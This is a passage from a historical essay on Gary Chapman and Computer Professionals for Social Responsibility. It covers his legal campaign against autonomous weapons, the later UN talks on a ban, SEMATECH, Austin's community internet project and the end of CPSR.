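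His plan faced a more basic obstacle. Only states can be parties to a case at the World Court, formally the International Court of Justice, so neither Chapman nor CPSR could have sued. A friendly government would have had trouble too, because the United States had ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1986, after Nicaragua sued it. That government would have needed a treaty giving the Court authority over the particular dispute. Iran relied on aviation treaties when it sued the United States over the *Vincennes* in 1989, and the two governments settled in 1996.

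A private group could, however, persuade the UN General Assembly to ask the Court for an advisory opinion, which is not binding but carries weight. An alliance of lawyers, peace activists and doctors did this over nuclear weapons in the 1990s. It included the international federation that Physicians for Social Responsibility, the model for CPSR, belonged to. In 1996 the Court answered that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake. Chapman's plan to approach both the UN and the Court could therefore have worked in principle, but he would first have had to win over a majority of governments.

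### Whether a robot could obey the law better

Supporters of autonomous weapons have also argued that machines could make war more lawful. According to Sauer's *Stopping Killer Robots*, they reason that robots feel no fear or stress, don't overreact, and have no instinct to protect themselves, so they could wait before returning fire. If a car approaches a checkpoint without slowing down, a soldier has a few seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber or merely confused, and may die if he guesses wrong. A robot could let the car come closer to find out.

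Chapman's own work gives this argument some support, because he had cited studies of overkill by high-altitude bomber crews, which show that people are not reliably humane in war. But a commander who sends a robot is further from the killing than those crews were, so the same studies give reason to expect that he would send it too readily.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes a case from Afghanistan in which a little girl was acting as a lookout for enemy fighters. His team did not consider shooting her. Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* reports his conclusion that a robot following the laws of war would have fired, because the law allowed it. A designer could add a rule against shooting children, but Scharre argues that somebody would have to think of every such rule beforehand. He also said that an autonomous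 weapon is "no more a legal agent than an M16 rifle is". This comparison supports keeping people in charge, but it also weakens Chapman's legal claim, since rifles cannot understand the law either and the law does not ban them for that.

Human Rights Watch relies more on the limits of the technology. In its 2025 report, it argues that machines miss subtle cues in human behaviour and cannot talk a frightened person out of a confrontation. Better machines can weaken these claims, as they can CPSR's objections of the 1980s. Human Rights Watch concedes this when it adds that other problems would remain even if the technology improved.

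A stronger reply is that the robot can hold its fire because nobody is aboard. A remotely controlled robot can also wait at the checkpoint while a person decides whether to shoot, and the Ranger's fibre would have allowed this. Supporters then have to explain why the machine should choose, and their best reasons are military. Enemies can jam or cut the link, and Sauer notes that removing the delay between machine and operator gives a tactical advantage. There are humanitarian exceptions, such as a missile that turns away when it detects people near its target too late for an operator to react. Gubrud conceded that this would be an improvement under the law, even though the machine would in effect be deciding whether to kill. This example supports letting machines call off attacks, but it gives little support to letting them start one.

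### What became of the plan

Chapman's article on autonomous weapons, the source of the $300 million spending estimate, appeared in the CPSR newsletter that autumn. The Stanford University bibliography lists the issue as volume 5, number 3, without an article title. The issue number may be wrong, because the autumn issues of 1986, 1989 and 1990 were all number 4, according to the references in Finn and DuPont.

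There is little sign that the campaign went further. Finn and DuPont do not mention it in their history of CPSR. Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records* (2019) lists folders named "Autonomous weapons" and "Lean, mean warrior robots" in box 11, but no folder title in the first thirteen boxes refers to the United Nations or the World Court. A folder named "Doomsday lawsuit" probably concerns an American court case about launching nuclear missiles on a computer's warning. Folder titles are weak evidence, and Chapman may have written letters or held meetings that are not reflected in the titles. He most likely made his case in print and never brought it before an international body.

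Chapman was not the first to raise the subject. The Stanford bibliography lists a June 1984 *Newsweek* article, "Birth of the Killer Robots", and a January 1985 item from the computer magazine *Byte*, "Autonomous Weapons and Human Responsibility". His plan to use international law is more distinctive, but there is no evidence that later campaigners knew of it. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) begins its survey of recent activism with the 2013 launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

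Lucy Suchman connects CPSR with the later movement. She had led the group's early discussions about moral and technical arguments, and in 2015 she signed an open letter in which thousands of AI and robotics researchers called for a ban. In *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, Suchman (2015) gave reasons close to those CPSR had used in the 1980s. She wrote that nobody had shown that a machine could reliably identify legitimate human targets, and that the laws of war depend on being able to assign responsibility. The article does not mention Chapman.

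### The later campaign and the UN talks

Non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012 and launched it publicly the next year. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, published in November 2012, argued that fully autonomous weapons could not meet the standards of international humanitarian law and that governments should ban them. Chapman had also begun from existing law, but he wanted a court to declare the weapons illegal, whereas the campaign wants governments to negotiate a new treaty. A ruling based on customary law would have applied to every state without waiting for signatures. A treaty can set clearer limits, but it binds only the states that join, and asking for one makes it easier for opponents to say that present law permits the weapons. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, later made the proposal closest to Chapman's approach. O'Connell's *Banning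 Autonomous Killing* recounts that in 2013 Wallach proposed that the US president sign an order declaring that attacks by fully autonomous weapons violate the law of war.

Many supporters of a ban now ask for less than CPSR did. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the AI researcher Stuart Russell excluded remotely piloted drones and anti-missile systems from the proposed ban. He did not object to military AI as such, and thought scientists had some obligation to help those willing to die to protect them. This narrower ban is easier for people who work on defence to accept, but it does not cover systems that advise commanders, which worried Chapman as much as the robots did.

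Human Rights Watch's proposed treaty would prohibit systems that operate without "meaningful human control" and any that target people, and would regulate the rest through limits on area, time and types of target. The Ranger's fibre and override would count in its favour, since an operator's ability to intervene is part of the proposed standard. But if the robot aimed at soldiers as well as vehicles, the treaty would prohibit it however good the override was. The United States has preferred a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", as Stop Killer Robots (2016) recorded at a UN meeting. An army could argue that it had exercised such judgment when it decided to send the robot out.

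Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its decisions require consensus, so a few states can prevent agreement. Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far* blames Russia in particular for blocking progress. Supporters of a treaty therefore turned to the General Assembly, which in late 2023 passed a resolution on the dangers of such weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026.

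By 2025 at least 129 countries supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, but this did not mean they agreed on what to prohibit. In September, *Warfare* (2026) described continuing support for a ban and continuing holdouts, and concluded that there was a better case for reasonable limits on use than for a pre-emptive ban. In November, a few weeks before the deadline, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) was still proposing a framework for deciding which weapons the term should cover.

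## From weapons to civilian technology policy

The end of the Cold War removed the enemy that the Pentagon had wanted SDI and its smart weapons to defeat. In the Educom Review interview *Gary Chapman* (1999), Chapman recalled asking what to do with the "peace dividend", the money the government would no longer need for defence, and hoping to move computer research "away from defense dependency". Stopping one weapon does not change who pays for computer science, and as long as the military pays for most of it, researchers have good reason to propose another. Chapman and Ornstein had both wanted a civilian agency to replace DARPA as the funder of AI research.

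Chapman began the 21st Century Project at CPSR to work on this. Its goal was to turn technology policy "toward peaceful, productive, and environmentally sound goals", according to the group's newsletter, quoted by Finn and DuPont. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for a planning phase, which the newsletter reported in autumn 1990, and also gave the project a larger grant of $100,000. Finn and DuPont date this grant to 1990, but they cite a newsletter issue from summer 1991, so it probably came after the planning money. According to The Austin Chronicle's *Gary Chapman*, the project started in Boston in 1991. In 1994 Chapman moved it to the Lyndon B. Johnson (LBJ) School of Public Affairs at the University of Texas at Austin, partly because his wife, the journalist Carol Flake, wanted to live nearer her family.

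Chapman first tried to list new goals for research, but soon decided that the harder problem was who would choose them. He spent several years looking for ways to get the government to consult a wider range of people. By 1999 he had settled on four requirements, which he set out in an interview quoted in Weblogsky's *Gary Chapman*: technology policy should be environmentally sustainable, encourage cooperation as well as competition in world trade, avoid favouring the wealthy, and let non-experts help shape it. He thought the Cold War had been the last "organizing principle" of technology policy, and that economic competitiveness, its usual replacement, did not unite people as well.

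During the Cold War, officials could also roughly rank projects by asking what each would do against the Soviet Union. Chapman's first three requirements provide no such ranking, since a cheaper chip may help poor families but poison the workers who make it. Somebody has to weigh the benefit against the harm, which is why the fourth requirement mattered so much to him.

### SEMATECH

The project's first practical test was SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers that researched better manufacturing methods in Austin. Through it, the Pentagon was paying to rescue an industry that sold mostly to civilians. Congress had authorised the defence money in December 1987. Physics Today reported in 1990 that SEMATECH had $200 million a year, half from DARPA and half from its members, and a research staff of about 650, half of them on loan from member companies.

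Chipmaking uses poisonous gases such as phosphine and arsine, and solvents linked to reproductive harm among workers. Environmental and labour groups argued that a publicly funded consortium should look for safer methods as well as cheaper ones. Lenny Siegel, one of the campaigners, had co-written the chapter on the economy in *Computers in Battle*. According to Plazola in *The Globalization of High Tech*, activists set up the Campaign for Responsible Technology in 1991 to give grassroots groups more say in technology policy.

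Finn and DuPont credit CPSR with leading a successful lobbying effort to make SEMATECH consult a coalition of these groups. Their evidence includes a 1991 newsletter item by Chapman, whose title says only that the 21st Century Project "helps" in the campaign. It is unclear how much the requirement achieved. In January 1992 The Christian Science Monitor's *Getting Silicon Valley Behind a Green Chip* described a frustrating exchange. After a meeting in August 1991, the campaigners asked SEMATECH which dangerous substances it used and how it planned to eliminate them, and got no answer. In September SEMATECH broke off the dialogue because a local organiser had criticised it in the press. In November it wrote that it was open to talks, but it still didn't send a list of the substances.

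SEMATECH had made some progress. It had replaced arsine gas with solid arsenic, which is easier to contain, and had shown how to purify and reuse acids. But outsiders could hardly judge its plans without knowing what chemicals it used. The permanent law, as it stands in the United States Code's *Semiconductor Research* (2015), gives workers and neighbours no seat on the advisory council, which consists of six officials, nine people from industry and one academic. Congress may have put the duty to consult in a separate defence act.

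Opinions also differ on whether SEMATECH saved the industry. GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992) found that American chipmakers seemed to have stopped losing ground to foreign competitors, but that SEMATECH's contribution was unclear. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, credits the consortium with helping to revive the industry and treats it as a model for the 2022 law that put $52 billion into American chipmaking.

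### The record of military research

Supporters of military funding could answer Chapman by pointing to what it had produced. Jet aircraft and electronics developed with defence money before they became large civilian industries. Armed forces will buy a new device while it is still too expensive for anyone else, and manufacturers learn from these early orders how to make it cheaply. Finn and DuPont note that in Silicon Valley's early decades the military bought about half of the region's chips.

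The American Prospect (1992) listed the supersonic airliner, synthetic fuels and the fast-breeder nuclear reactor among the conspicuous failures of civilian programmes. Each was an attempt to develop a particular commercial product with public money. The magazine also complained that opponents of technology policy dwell on such failures, whereas private investors focus more on their successes.

The best example for the military's supporters is the internet, which grew out of a DARPA network and on which Chapman's later work depended. But the military had most of the money for computing for much of this period, so it also had most of the successes. Nobody can say what a civilian agency would have done with the same budget. The failures in the magazine's list are also evidence against choosing commercial products in advance, but Chapman was not proposing that. His stronger point was that civilian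 industry had gained from research the country was buying for its defence, and once the threat had shrunk, it made less sense to keep paying for weapons in the hope of useful by-products.

Others had reached similar conclusions. George Brown's *New Ways of Looking at US Science and Technology* (1994) called for science to serve social progress, economic growth and the environment now that the Cold War was over. Brown chaired the House committee on science, so Chapman's ideas had a powerful sympathiser in Washington. Brown lost the chair after the Republicans won Congress that November. Chapman told Educom Review that the committees' agenda then changed drastically, and that he and many others in public-interest work turned to local communities because they had less chance of influencing national policy.

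### Citizens and the internet in Texas

At the LBJ School, Chapman taught seminars on technology policy. He said a central concern of the project was how to "bring citizens to the table" when decisions involve complex technical issues. He reached a much larger audience through "Digital Nation", his column for the *Los Angeles Times*. According to UT News' *LBJ School Faculty Member, Renowned Internet Policy Expert Gary Chapman*, it ran from 1995 to 2001 and appeared in more than 200 newspapers and websites.

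His column of 16 October 2000, reprinted in Educational CyberPlayGround's *Stirring the "Dot-Whatever" Pot*, shows how he argued for public involvement. It concerned ICANN, the non-profit corporation that manages internet addresses, which was deciding how many new endings, such as ".web" or ".kids", to allow alongside ".com". Large companies wanted few new endings because they would have to police each one for misuse of their trademarks. Two of ICANN's critics thought that restricting the number would curtail free speech. Chapman wrote that such decisions would have "a profound influence" on privacy, censorship and the balance of power between governments, companies and individuals.

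ICANN had just let internet users around the world elect five members of its board, and both critics had won seats. By Chapman's count, the board still had 19 appointed members. One of the critics, the engineer Karl Auerbach, expected to be frustrated in everything he tried, but he told Chapman that being on the inside mattered because nobody could shut him up there. The campaigners at SEMATECH had no position on the inside.

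Chapman worked locally in East Austin, around Eleventh and Twelfth Streets, where few people had computers and, by his account, the median annual income was about $6,000. According to the Public Sphere Project, in 1995 he worked on the grant application that led to Austin Free-Net, which installed the city's first public internet stations. The network started with terminals in every public library, then expanded to churches, schools, recreation centres and community policing centres. People who took its free classes had to promise to teach others what they had learned.

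At one of the first training sessions, Chapman's team showed residents websites from around the country and the world. The residents asked instead about a disputed vote on borrowing money for local schools, which the team had not expected and had to look up. Then the residents asked how they could share their own opinions about the vote with everyone. Chapman considered this a breakthrough because the residents had stopped being spectators. His team later provided digital cameras and a way to make web pages without learning to code.

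From this experience Chapman concluded that subsidising computers for poor people was "misdirected". Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, had suggested giving poor Americans laptops, which the journalist Michael Kinsley estimated would cost $40 billion. Chapman credited Gingrich with raising the issue of inequality. But price could not fully explain the gap in internet use, because African Americans used the internet less than other Americans at every income level. Chapman suspected that one reason was that they found little online about their own communities, though he acknowledged that researchers disagreed about how much such neighbourhoods differed from others. He had better evidence for shared terminals, which were cheaper and came with volunteers to help users. Managing the volunteers proved harder than finding them, because skilled people often forgot what beginners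 did not know.

### From limiting computers to promoting them

CPSR changed too, partly because it was short of money. Membership fell to 2,100 by 1991 and 1,800 by 1995. Foundation grants had stopped, and when Chapman left, the group could not afford to replace him immediately. In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new and well-funded organisation that defended civil liberties online, gave CPSR $275,000 for work on that subject, the largest donation in its history. Chapman, who was still director, had helped to introduce the topic in the mid-1980s, when he and Ornstein wanted more variety in the newsletter and happened to receive good articles on civil liberties.

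Some early members disliked the result. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist and former CPSR president, complained that lawyers were doing most of the civil liberties work and that their arguments were not technical. Ornstein agreed that CPSR had no special expertise on most of these questions. The Washington office, under Marc Rotenberg, nevertheless became effective at lobbying, and in 1994 CPSR helped launch the Electronic Privacy Information Center with Rotenberg as its head.

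Finn and DuPont argue that over these years CPSR went from trying to limit computers to promoting them. They use two terms from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg. On a "substantivist" view, a technology carries particular values and shapes society accordingly, so people may have to refuse it. On an "instrumentalist" view, technology is a tool that people can design for good ends. Finn and DuPont think the instrumentalist view left CPSR with little to say against a rich computer industry that professed good intentions. CPSR's *A Computer and Information Technologies Platform* (1992), written by the Berkeley chapter's peace and justice group, gives them some support because its goals include "broad and equal access" to computers.

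CPSR also opposed an FBI plan to use its national crime database to track people, including some who had not been charged with a crime. Its case still rested partly on technical reliability. It argued that the database was unreliable and would flag the wrong people, much as it had argued that missile-defence software would fail. The FBI dropped the plan, and CPSR's president, Eric Roberts, wrote that the group's 1988 report had been publicly credited for the decision.

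Chapman's career fits the argument in one respect, since he went from opposing computer systems to helping people get them. In 2010 he co-founded Big Gig Austin, which campaigned for Google to build its fast fibre network in the city. But he did not assume that more computers were always better. In 1998, when the chairman of the Texas education board wanted to spend the textbook budget on laptops, Chapman objected that "nobody wants to read long passages of text on a laptop computer", though that objection has since dated.

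Chapman's account of East Austin is also closer to the substantivist view than Finn and DuPont's argument suggests. He thought the early web reflected the interests of the affluent people who used it most, and that poorer residents noticed this immediately. Unlike a strict substantivist, he believed they could change the web by adding their own material. He could also put terminals in libraries without giving up his objections to military computing, because mistakes in a library do not kill people. Finn and DuPont's argument therefore describes CPSR's priorities better than Chapman's beliefs.

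### Later military work and the end of CPSR

Chapman kept up his interest in military technology through a long collaboration with Italian disarmament groups, including ISODARCO, an international school on disarmament and conflict. In September 2003, six months after the United States invaded Iraq, he was on the programme of the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei's *XV Amaldi Conference on Problems of Global Security* (2003) in Helsinki. His subject was the American "revolution in military affairs", the theory that sensors, networks and precise weapons were transforming war. In 1985 he had mocked similar hopes behind the Army's AirLand Battle doctrine. Richard Garwin, the physicist who had argued against SDI at Stanford, was also on the programme, with precision munitions as his subject.

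Near the end of his life, Chapman was planning a project with former US senator Bill Bradley to put the federal budget online as open data that citizens could examine, according to Duffy. He died of an apparent heart attack on 14 December 2010, during a kayaking trip in Guatemala.

CPSR lasted little more than two years after Chapman's death. On 7 May 2013 Doug Schuler, a longtime member, announced that it had dissolved, and observed that people no longer joined membership organisations as they once had. He added that the issues raised by computers in war remained, that the group's original focus was probably still pertinent, and that cheap drones definitely were. In the same message he announced that Chapman had won CPSR's final Norbert Wiener Award, for "tireless efforts to promote human values within an increasingly computerized world". Parnas had received the first, in 1987, for his work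 on software reliability and his campaign against SDI.
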